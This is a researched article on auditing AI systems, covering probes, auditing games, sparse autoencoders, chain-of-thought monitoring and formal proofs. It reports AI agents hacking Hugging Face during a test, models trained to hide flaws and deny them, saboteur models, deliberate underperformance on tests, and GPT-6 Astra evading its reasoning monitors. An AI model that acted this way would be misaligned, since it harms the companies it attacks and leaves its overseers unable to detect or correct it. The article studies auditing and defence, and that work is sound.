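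The fall also weakens Casper and colleagues' argument about the user's politics, which was that if no classifier can find a piece of information in the activations, the model probably doesn't use it. The probe failed on Llama's changed answers, but that didn't mean Llama was honest. An auditor would have to try many kinds of classifier before treating their failure as evidence that the information isn't there. Goyal and colleagues similarly say of their whole study that a better method might achieve more with the same resources.

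### How far the results apply

The classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and learned from artificial data, so they were much simpler than Rotterdam's model, which had 315 variables. The language models were closer to commercial systems, but the probes learned from lies that the models were instructed to tell, and the study covered only one kind of audit for models of that size. Goyal and colleagues say that their results don't represent every possible audit.

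They also had to know the right answers in advance to measure the probe's errors. They had calculated each classifier's fairness gap themselves, and the lies in Liars' Bench were already labelled. A real auditor usually lacks these answers, so she can't work out how much access she needs by repeating the experiment on the system she is auditing.

The probes used only part of what white-box access includes. They read activations but didn't use the weights or gradients directly, and they couldn't train the audited model further. Casper and colleagues rely heavily on those options. Gradients let an auditor search efficiently for inputs that make a model fail, and further training can reveal whether a harmful ability that the developer tried to remove is still there. The finding that extra layers add little to lie detection is not evidence about the value of these methods. In an earlier exercise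 that Goyal and colleagues cite, auditors with the weights and training data found a language model's hidden objective, while a team without them did not.

### Six days at OpenAI

Outside auditors rarely get to choose their access. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI publicly accepted responsibility on 21 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI then let three researchers investigate, two from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research. Goyal and colleagues call this the only external investigation, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also engaged outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings.

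The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and agreed with the company to answer seven questions, mostly about what the agents had done and why. They were not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, how training had led to the behaviour, or whether it was part of a broader pattern.

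About 95% of the agents were copies of an internal research model that the investigators could not query. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the model, and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The investigators had records of one event, but they couldn't change a condition and run the model again, as Lighthouse could with Rotterdam's model.

Having more records made a difference. OpenAI had planned a two-day visit but invited the researchers back twice, and the number of transcripts grew from about 285 to about 1,300. Until the third visit, the researchers thought a name in the agents' messages referred to a phase of a project, but it was the name of one of the agents.

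Many transcripts were too long to read in the time available, so the researchers delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model that ran the other 5% or so of the agents. They found errors in its work and say they can't rule out that it misled them. This is another case of displacement, but here the researchers had no set of labelled examples with which to measure the problem.

OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from the general scope and terms of the investigation. METR says the company removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the report notes it. It also acknowledges that some decisions about drafting and redaction were affected by its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, though it stands by its findings. One reader, commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*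 on the forum LessWrong, objected that such a report shouldn't be called independent, because future access depends on OpenAI's goodwill.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company, would have more time and could get to know its systems before something went wrong. Goyal and colleagues describe a trade-off between having a few embedded evaluators with significant access and having more outside auditors with less access but more independence. They cite a partnership on embedded evaluation that Anthropic announced in September 2026 with Accenture, which helped build Rotterdam's model. Embedding evaluators doesn't settle who decides what they may publish.

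A law could take some of these decisions away from the company. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the bill also sets requirements for access, reporting and the publication of results. The audits don't become mandatory until 1 January 2028. The law firm Skadden explains in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that the auditor checks whether the developer is complying with the Act. An auditor could confirm that a company had published and followed its safety plan, yet still be unable to explain why the company's agents had attacked another company.

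## Audits of language models with a planted objective

An auditor who finds nothing wrong with a language model usually can't tell whether the model is sound or she missed something. The researchers who visited OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack knew what the agents had done, but nobody could tell them whether their explanation was right. In an *auditing game*, one group trains a model to have a particular flaw, and auditors who don't know what the flaw is try to find it. Because the first group knows the flaw, it can check the auditors' answers and count how often an audit succeeds.

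In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, Anthropic treats such games as a way to test whether its own audits catch everything. But a game that uses only flawed models measures only what auditors miss. An auditor who accused every model of something would do well in it, so a full test also needs models with nothing planted in them.

### Three teams out of four

Samuel Marks and colleagues ran one of these games for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They gave a model a hidden objective based on reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting weaknesses in the scoring instead of doing the task well. Three of the four teams identified the objective, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). Those three teams had the model's weights and training data, and the fourth had neither.

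This supports Casper and colleagues' case for more access, but it doesn't show which kind of access mattered. They don't count training data as part of white-box access, and an auditor who searches it can learn where a model got an objective without learning anything about how the model computes its replies. The auditor also needs some idea of what to search for, which interpretability tools may provide by translating the model's activations into terms people can read. Since only one team failed, the difference could also be due to skill or luck.

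People can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Anthropic therefore had an AI agent play it many times. The agent could chat with the model, search the training data by meaning and use interpretability tools. It found the objective in 13% of attempts and tended to stick with an early hypothesis. To counter this, Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. These figures may be too high, because Anthropic had used this game to develop the agent.

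Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the data search were both key to winning. In one of its examples, the tools led the agent to suspect that a model recommended bottled water too often, but the agent had good reason to believe this only after a further check confirmed it.

Anthropic built two other agents. One writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and in 88% of runs its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The other holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person had to read the many suspicious conversations it produced.

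### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites activations

Reading a model's neurons one at a time rarely helps, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, and so stores each concept as a pattern across many of them. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that tries to recover these patterns. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe how it works. It rewrites each activation as a sum:

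activation ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

The activation here is the whole list of numbers that one layer produces for one word. Each d, called a direction, is a list of the same length that stands for one *feature*. Each z is the strength of that feature for that word, and most are zero. In the main experiments, an activation had 2,304 numbers and the autoencoder had 73,728 features, of which roughly 80 to 320 were active at a time.

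To train one, researchers run the language model on a large amount of text and record its activations. The autoencoder calculates the strengths, rebuilds each activation from them, and then adjusts its own weights to reduce this total:

(difference between the activation and its reconstruction)² + λ × (z₁ + z₂ + … + zₘ)

The first part rewards accuracy, and the second penalises using many features, with λ setting the weight of the penalty. Some versions limit the number of active features instead.

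Suppose an activation has only two numbers, 1.2 and 1.6, and the autoencoder has features with the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). It can rebuild the activation exactly from 1.2 of the first feature and 1.6 of the second, or from 2 of the third. The strengths add up to 2.8 with the first two features and 2 with the third, so the penalty favours the third. If that feature is active mostly in texts about invoices, somebody may label it "invoices". The penalty would favour the same feature even if the language model itself treated the two numbers separately.

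### How a label can go wrong

A single layer can have hundreds of thousands of features, according to the LessWrong post *Automating interpretability with agents*, so language models write most of the labels. The usual method is to collect the passages in which a feature is most active and ask a language model what they have in common. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes a common way to score a label. A language model is given the label and some passages with highlighted words, and must identify the passages where the highlighted words are the ones that activate the feature.

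Feature labels can be missing or wrong before anyone uses them. The autoencoder doesn't rebuild activations perfectly, so whatever it leaves out has no feature and gets no label. A label based on the examples that activate a feature most strongly may not fit the examples that activate it weakly. A feature may also respond to two unrelated things, in which case no short label will be right.

Better labellers may not solve this. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports that human experts' feature labels scored 58%, compared with 84% for a standard automated method and 82% for an agent that could run its own tests. It treats this as weak evidence that the features themselves limit the scores. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) have agents propose competing labels and write prompts to decide between them,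 which should catch some labels that fit only the first examples.

Even an accurate label describes only when a feature is active, but an auditor wants to know what the feature does. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) ranked features by how closely their activity correlated with a behaviour. In one example, an auditor who trusted this ranking would have reported the wrong feature. Switching off the top feature barely changed the probability that the model would produce the word "Turkish", while switching off the 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403, even though this altered the activation much less.

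### Switching features off

The remedy is to suppress the feature and check whether the behaviour weakens, as it should if the feature drives it. An auditor can do this without a second tool to explain the autoencoder.

The clearest success comes from *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026). The researchers planted three objectives in each of two models: promoting an invented dessert brand, Lunaria Mousse; arguing for Ptolemy's epicycles; and inserting praise of the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The features that best separated affected replies from ordinary ones were active on phrases such as "signature mousse cakes". When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the average rate at which the objectives appeared across the six cases fell from 1.000 to 0.000.

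This is good evidence that the features were related to the objectives. But the researchers found them by comparing prompts that brought out each objective with prompts that didn't, and an auditor can make that comparison only if she already suspects the objective.

Other interventions have been less predictable. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that strengthening a feature can have different effects on different prompts, sometimes the opposite of what was intended. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that causal claims about features are often impossible to falsify and tend not to hold for new kinds of input. Testing a feature on a hundred prompts therefore shows an auditor only what it does on similar prompts.

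An auditor would save time if she could predict the effect of changing a feature before she changed it. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) tries to do this with statistics about each feature that take little compute, and its authors knew of no earlier method. In the "Turkish" example, a single gradient calculation closely predicted both effects, but such a calculation is accurate only for small changes and requires white-box access.

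The intervention can also contain an ordinary bug. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) describes a test in which an autoencoder recovered known features with perfect precision. The matching procedure treated a direction and its exact opposite as equally good, which matters only when someone intervenes along that direction. The first version of the code always pushed the same way, so for some features it would have tested the reverse of what the label implied. The researchers fixed this by recording the sign of each match.

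### Features from networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. The random copies had learned nothing about language, but in many cases, especially with the larger models, labels for their features scored about as well as labels for the trained models' features.

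The labels weren't necessarily wrong. Many features of the random networks responded to one particular word, and a random network still preserves differences between words. In the trained networks, but not the random ones, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect if they stood for more abstract ideas. The label scores didn't reflect this difference. Hatherley and colleagues had noted the same weakness in older explanation methods.

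Korznikov and colleagues randomised the autoencoder instead of the language model. They fixed some of its parts at random values, or let them move only a limited distance from where they started, and trained the rest. The partly random versions did almost as well on the standard tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the variation in activations that it rebuilds | 0.85 | 0.79 |
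| Label score | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Recognising known concepts from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Making targeted changes to the model's outputs | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The last row suggests that features can be useful for changing a model's behaviour without being the units in which the model works, which is awkward for anyone who relies on interventions. However, one of the three partly random versions is less random than it sounds. Its directions had to keep a similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Each direction could still reach a similarity of up to 0.6 with a useful direction unrelated to its starting point, so this version could still learn a good deal from training.

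Their other experiment avoids this problem because they invented the features themselves. They generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on these activations. All four reconstructed about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth recovered 43%. Nearly all the features the autoencoders recovered were common ones.

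Repeated training runs also produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same model and text, changing only the random starting values. In one case, the runs shared only 30% of their features. They conclude that the list of features from a run is a useful way to break up activations, but not a complete inventory of what the model uses.

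Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, offer a partial defence. The features that reappear from run to run carry most of the information needed to rebuild activations and predict the model's outputs, while each of the other, unstable features has little effect. An auditor could therefore train several autoencoders and rely on the features they share. This should work for behaviour that appears often, but it is less reassuring for a backdoor, because the unstable features mostly respond to rare surface details of the text, and a backdoor's signal may be one of those details.

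### 56 models and 13 sets of tools

Sheshadri and colleagues tested whether the tool helps anyone find a flaw. They trained 56 versions of a model with 70 billion weights, giving each version one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations, flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They also trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the model it was auditing, and in most runs it had one additional tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and another language model judged whether any of them was right. The researchers ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for 896 audits per set. None of the tools searched the training data, so this experiment measures what interpretability adds without such a search.

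| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Audits that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| A helper model that writes varied texts for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |
| A helper model that gets the audited model to write users' messages | 53.2% |
| A helper model that writes the openings of the audited model's replies | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
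| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
| A tool that changes activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any type of model. The five white-box tools together raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest models to audit, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. The same tools lowered the success rate by more than three percentage points on the models with the strongest training against confessing.

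Even 58% is a generous figure, because the agent succeeded if just one of its ten guesses was correct. A real auditor with the same list would not know which guess was right, and would have to rule out up to nine wrong ones.

A tool that produces the right clue doesn't always help the agent, a problem Sheshadri and colleagues call the *tool-to-agent gap*. One model had learned to cheat on programming problems by writing code that recognises the test cases. The autoencoder's features pointed strongly to the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. In other cases, agents hardly used the tool. Those that could have the model continue raw text never did so in two thirds of their runs. The honesty tool misled agents by making models report faults they didn't have.

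Some tools helped the agent discover one model's bias against AI regulation. With ordinary chat, it found the bias in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, it succeeded in eight, because features concerning regulation and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. It succeeded in 14 runs with a tool that answers questions about activations in plain language, and in 15 with two of the helper models.

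Auditors may still need the weights. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly weak auditor by 2026 standards, and Sheshadri and colleagues say the gap may narrow as agents become more capable. They also cite a game by Jordan Taylor and colleagues in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests. The best tool depended on the flaw and how the model's makers had planted it.

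### Behaviour that nobody planted

A planted flaw may be unusually easy to find. *AuditBench* cites *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) as evidence that training a model on one narrow subject changes a small, readable part of its activations. A model trained to promote a dessert may have dessert-related activations even in conversations about something else. Real flaws could be more diffuse. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) adds that how easily auditors can interpret a planted flaw depends strongly on the training method.

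*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) therefore studied mistakes and oddities that nobody had planted. In one case, Google's Gemma model had to explain a function called randomNum, whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, the function returns whole numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma gave the wrong upper limit in 26 of 30 replies. An AI agent suspected that the names were misleading Gemma and changed them to "a" and "b". The mistake then appeared in only one of 30 replies.

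The researchers collected thousands of such experiments and used them to test three interpretability tools, including sparse autoencoders. A second agent read a conversation and a proposed edit to the prompt, then predicted whether the edit would change the behaviour. It made some predictions from the conversation alone and others with a tool. On 1,294 predictions about Gemma, none of the tools helped. Depending on the settings, they changed the agent's AUROC by between −0.012 and +0.004, which is no more than chance would explain.

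All three tools had helped in earlier games with planted flaws. Karvonen and colleagues attribute the difference to what an auditor has to look for. A planted flaw often puts something unrelated to the conversation into the activations, such as a secret word, and the auditor can find it by looking for what doesn't belong. In the randomNum case, the cause was already in the prompt. The tools usually detected both the cause and the behaviour but not the link between them. Among the edits that changed the behaviour, one tool's output included the causal link for only 0.6%.

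The tools also did not seem essential for coming up with explanations. The researchers took four published cases in which a tool had suggested why a model behaved strangely, and gave two older Claude models only a description of the behaviour. The models' first three guesses included the right cause in at least 60% of attempts. Choosing between the guesses is harder. The randomNum experiment tested them by editing the prompt and counting the results, much as Burrell had done with her spam filter.

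The comparison put the tools at some disadvantage, because the agent could only read activations and not change them. This restriction was necessary because an agent that could change activations could have run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. Interpretability tools are most useful for questions that no such experiment can settle, such as whether a model behaved well only because it had recognised a test. But nobody can check the tools' answers to those questions, so a poor result on questions that can be checked is a reason to doubt the tools on the others too.

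### A model's written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Auditors can read this *chain of thought* as an account of how the model reached its result, and it is much easier to follow than a list of features. But it may not match the model's actual computation, so auditors need to test its fidelity, as they would with any other explanation.

In the usual test, researchers add a hint to a question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B, and then remove it. If the answer changes, the hint mattered, and faithful reasoning should have mentioned it. Karvonen and colleagues report that Peter Hase and Christopher Potts improved faithfulness by 35 percentage points on questions with planted hints, but by only two points on general benchmark questions with the same method. Written reasoning, like the interpretability tools, therefore gives good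 results on planted causes and weak ones elsewhere. Karvonen and colleagues also found that in some ordinary conversations the reasoning was misleading about what had caused the behaviour.

In two related experiments, a model's account of its own behaviour deserved about as much trust as a well-informed outside model's. When the researchers asked a large model to explain answers it had already given, it was right about the influence of the hint 59% of the time, and 68% after training. A different model that had only read the conversation was right 64% of the time. In the other experiment, two smaller models learned to predict how editing a prompt would affect either their own behaviour or each other's. They predicted their own behaviour no better than the other model's.

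A model's written reasoning can still expose a bad intention if the model states it openly, and developers monitor the reasoning for this purpose. This check became weaker with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on 3 September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the model's *monitorability*, meaning how much its reasoning reveals to a monitor, is lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and in some tests it avoided detection. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes the accompanying system card, which calls the decrease "substantial". The article also mentions a 2025 paper by several OpenAI researchers and others that called this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

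Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade its monitors. OpenAI also says that Astra respects safety restrictions better than its predecessor, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Astra's lower monitorability makes the drop in flags harder to interpret. If the flagging system relied on the model's written reasoning, part of the drop could be due to that reasoning revealing less. OpenAI concludes that auditors need techniques beyond reading the chain of thought.

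The problem may grow. According to Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several safety experts were alarmed that Astra uses looped Transformers, a design that passes activations through the same layers repeatedly. They feared that other companies would take the design further, until models reasoned in steps that people can't read at all. They didn't necessarily think the design made Astra's own reasoning harder to monitor.

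### How much a clean result should reassure anyone

Anthropic has used auditing agents on Claude 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, models in which nobody had planted a flaw. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested how far such audits could be trusted. They applied a lighter version of the company's procedure to five models, three of which had learned to sabotage Anthropic's work. One human auditor, working with an automated agent, classified all five correctly within two hours.

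This game included sound models, so it could also have exposed false accusations. The auditor made none, though he found one of the sound models giving a clearly false report. But the agent's summaries and scores pointed to only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but averaging over about 2,100 conversations hid them until the auditor read the most suspicious conversations himself. The saboteurs also didn't try to hide their sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues say that a model that noticed it was being tested might behave well throughout the test.

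Suppose that one model in ten has a hidden flaw and that audits produce no false positives. If audits find 58% of flaws, the best rate in *AuditBench*, a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 10% to about 4.5%. If they find only 22.2%, the average for the models that were hardest to audit, the chance falls to about 8%. Both calculations assume that real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, but the evidence from unplanted behaviour suggests that they may be harder to find.

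Success at finding planted flaws is therefore a reason to use a method, but a weak reason to trust a model that passes. Failure is more informative, because an audit that misses flaws its designers know about shouldn't reassure anyone about flaws they don't know about. A positive finding doesn't depend on auditing games in the same way. If an auditor changes a prompt or suppresses a feature and the behaviour changes as she predicted, she has good evidence about that behaviour, whether or not somebody planted it.

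## Small networks whose workings were turned into proofs

An auditor who edits a prompt or suppresses a feature tests an explanation only on the inputs she tries, whereas a mathematical proof can cover every possible input. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) worked out how some very small networks function, then used that explanation to prove that each network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all possible inputs.

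### Finding the largest of four numbers

Each network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs. Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random examples, less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the networks got 99.92% of all inputs right.

The networks are transformers, but with a single layer and about 8,300 weights, fewer than Burrell's digit recogniser has. The layer is an *attention head*, which assigns each of the four numbers a share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1. Each number then contributes to the scores of the 64 possible answers in proportion to its share, and the network outputs the answer with the highest score.

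Gross and colleagues found from the weights that the head gives larger numbers more attention. A number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as one that is smaller by 1. If the input is 10, 20, 49 and 50, 50 gets about 77% of the attention, 49 gets about 23%, and the other two get almost none. The head then copies what it attends to, because nearly every number adds most to the score of the answer equal to itself. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about 7, but this matters only when all four input numbers are that small, which happens in roughly one input in 8,000.

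Some of the weights also make attention depend on the order of the numbers. Switching off this dependence left average accuracy almost unchanged, at 99.93%, so the explanation doesn't need to include it.

### From an explanation to a guaranteed bound

This explanation could still be wrong, so the proof doesn't assume it. The proof combines a theorem with a calculation. The theorem covers every network of this design and states that a particular calculation on the weights never gives a number above the network's true accuracy. Someone then runs the calculation on one network:

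true accuracy over all inputs ≥ calculated bound

The explanation helps researchers choose a short calculation that still gives a high bound. If they have misunderstood the network, the bound will be low, perhaps zero, but still true. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore presents the method as a way to assess mechanistic explanations wherever they come from.

This answers part of Durán and Jongsma's regress argument. An auditor could use an explanation from a source she neither understands nor trusts, because the bound is valid even if the explanation is wrong.

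The simplest calculation is to run the network on every input and count the correct answers. This gives the exact accuracy but requires no understanding of the network.

A shorter proof uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. Gross and colleagues proved that the network must get the input 30, 40, 50, 20 right if it gets certain simpler inputs right, such as 30, 30, 50, 20 and 40, 40, 50, 20. Each simpler input has the same largest and last numbers as the original, and at most one other value. The calculation checks only the simpler inputs and assumes the least favourable order. The computation required grows with the cube of the number of possible values, so they call it the cubic proof.

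Even shorter proofs use the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. They group all the numbers well below the largest and assume that each does as much harm as the worst of them. If the calculation can't show that the network answers correctly in this worst case, it counts the network as wrong on the whole group of inputs.

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the networks |
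|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check simpler inputs (cubic) | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 70.2% |
| Group them, and reduce attention to a simple pattern | 4 million | 67.5% |
| Group them, without a refinement for adding worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |
| Group them, with a crude estimate of one minor component | 2 million | 0.0003% |

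The refinement doubles the bound with about the same amount of computation. Without it, the calculation adds up worst cases that can't occur together because they give the same input number different values. The proof in the last row is valid but useless, since it guarantees correct outputs for only about 57 of the 16.8 million inputs.

At one operation per second, a person would need about 4.5 million years to follow the first proof, more than a year for the cubic proof and about 24 days for the third. A person could follow the third proof in principle, but would learn much less from it about the network's accuracy. Even the cubic proof gives no guarantee for almost 790,000 inputs, although the average network gets only about 13,000 wrong.

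With four numbers, the shorter proofs are unnecessary because a computer can run every input. With 20 numbers, running every input would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof took less than two minutes and guaranteed an average accuracy of at least 88.4%. That guarantee is much weaker than the estimate of about 99.5% from samples, but it doesn't depend on which inputs were sampled.

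### How fidelity affects the bound

Gross and colleagues measured how much of a network each proof leaves unexplained by counting the values the proof still has to establish by trial. A proof that runs every input has about a billion such values, the cubic proof has about 16,000, and the shorter proofs have between 4,000 and 8,000. The shorter proofs therefore rely on more understanding of the network.

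Among proofs of the same length, higher fidelity went with tighter bounds. Several proofs treat attention as a single pattern that depends on the size of the number, and networks that fit this pattern more closely tended to get higher bounds. Even in the clearest case, the fit accounted for only about 41% of the variation in bounds between networks.

Across all the proofs, however, those that used more understanding of the network tended to give worse bounds. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. Researchers who understand a network better can leave more out of the calculation, but they have to assume the worst case for whatever they leave out. A bound is therefore weak evidence of an explanation's quality unless the length of the proof is also known.

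The explanation is also incomplete. Gross and colleagues know that the head copies numbers but not how its weights do so, so they had to compute that part in full. They add that their proofs didn't lead to qualitatively new insights about the networks.

### Why small errors ruin long proofs

The attention pattern comes from multiplying several tables of weights, and the product is very close to a simple pattern. Replacing the product with that pattern introduces only a small error. Gross and colleagues tried to shorten the proof by simplifying each table before multiplying, but then they had to assume that the small errors combine in the worst possible way. The error they had to allow for was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, which made the bound useless.

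Errors can build up from layer to layer in the same way. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) uses this rule:

error after a layer ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error

K is the most that a layer can magnify a difference in its input. Suppose K is 2 for every layer and each layer adds a new error of 0.01. The proof must then allow for an error of 0.01 after one layer, 0.03 after two and 10.23 after ten. The real errors may largely cancel out, but a proof can't assume this without a reason why they would. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no such reason short enough for people to understand.

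They suggest that researchers might settle for guarantees about typical cases instead of the worst case. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), discusses one such alternative, which ARC calls a heuristic explanation, and shares a draft by Gabriel Wu that applies it to the same kind of network. A heuristic explanation could avoid extremely pessimistic bounds, but it would not be a proof. Assuming typical behaviour would be risky if someone might have hidden a backdoor in the network.

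### From 8,300 weights to 33 million

Later work has applied the method to other small networks. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) studied networks that learn the rules for combining elements of a mathematical group, such as the rotations and reflections of a square. Earlier researchers had claimed to understand these networks but had missed much of their internal structure. The paper's fuller explanation produced bounds for a large fraction of the networks. The failed proofs were also informative, because many of the remaining networks turned out not to work as the explanation described.

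*Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) is about networks that learned clock arithmetic (on a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2). Earlier researchers had either left one component unexplained or described it by listing its output for every input, which is accurate but no simpler than the component itself.

In these early studies, researchers had to write a proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* outlines how to derive such proofs automatically from a *crosscoder*, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that describes many layers with one set of features. The main experiments used a language model that writes short stories and has 33 million weights, about 4,000 times as many as the networks of Gross and colleagues. The method gave meaningful bounds only for individual layers of one type. For the whole model, the errors were too large to guarantee anything.

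The main difficulty is that features interact. The calculation is simplest when one feature dominates the input to each neuron, but the strongest feature made up only 30% of that input on average. The researchers raised its share to 80% by penalising interactions during the crosscoder's training, but this made the reconstruction of the model's activations about 20% worse. This work might eventually lead to a bound for the whole story-writing model, but the models that Sheshadri and colleagues audited are about 2,000 times larger.

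### What Rice's theorem forbids

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no general method can verify whether a sufficiently general AI system is safe. The argument relies on a theorem that Henry Rice published in 1953, which *Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2024) states as "Any nontrivial extensional property of TMs [Turing machines] is undecidable."

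A TM, or Turing machine, is an idealised computer with unlimited memory. A property of TMs is extensional if it depends only on the output a machine gives for each input, and nontrivial if some machines have it and others don't. A property is undecidable if no single procedure can correctly determine, for every machine, whether the machine has it. For example, no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever recommend a fatal dose of a drug.

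The theorem doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, or a procedure that gives correct answers for many programs and no answer for the rest. It applies to machines that can compute without limit, whereas an image-classifying network finishes after a fixed number of steps. If the network has finitely many possible inputs, someone could in principle test it on all of them, as Gross and colleagues did. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) therefore calls the question decidable for such networks, though "untractable". It adds that engineers don't need a test for arbitrary systems if they build theirs from components with known properties.

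*Extensional Properties of Recurrent Neural Networks* extends Rice's theorem to idealised networks that feed their results back into themselves. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) derives a similar limit on reverse engineering circuits that can be in infinitely many states. Real computers have finite memory, but an AI agent that keeps notes and runs for weeks is closer to these idealised machines than an image classifier is.

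*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* also argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem that some systems may be safe even though nobody can prove it within a given formal framework. This is a good reason not to expect a proof for every safe system, but it doesn't count against a proof that someone has found.

### Why finite networks are still hard to verify

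For finite networks, the obstacle is the amount of work. The perceptron described earlier can compute AND or OR, and with a negative weight it can compute NOT, so a network of perceptrons can represent any logical formula. Checking whether any input makes such a network answer yes means checking whether the formula can ever be true. This is the satisfiability problem. No known method solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. With 50 yes-or-no inputs, there are about 10¹⁵ combinations.

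The same difficulty affects the search for a *circuit*, a small part of a network that accounts for its behaviour. Suppose an auditor wants the smallest circuit that agrees with the network on every input. The simplest candidate always answers no. It matches the network only if no input makes the network answer yes, so she has to solve the satisfiability problem just to accept or reject this candidate.

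Explaining a single decision can be even harder. In *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Network Decisions*, Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2019) considered the problem of finding a small set of inputs that is enough to determine a decision with a given probability, such as a few pixels that nearly always lead to the same diagnosis. They proved that this problem belongs to a class that is generally infeasible to solve. Unless problems like satisfiability turn out to have fast solutions, no fast method can always find a set reasonably close in size to the smallest one.

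These hardness results concern the worst case, and a particular network may be much easier. Gross and colleagues avoided checking every input because a weighted average has a convenient structure. They note that most earlier verification work proved only *local robustness*, meaning that small changes to a given input don't change the answer. Such a proof could show that slight noise in one photograph wouldn't change a diagnosis, but not that the diagnosis was right. Researchers have kept working on proofs despite the hardness results. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), for example, concerns automated methods that find circuits with provable guarantees.

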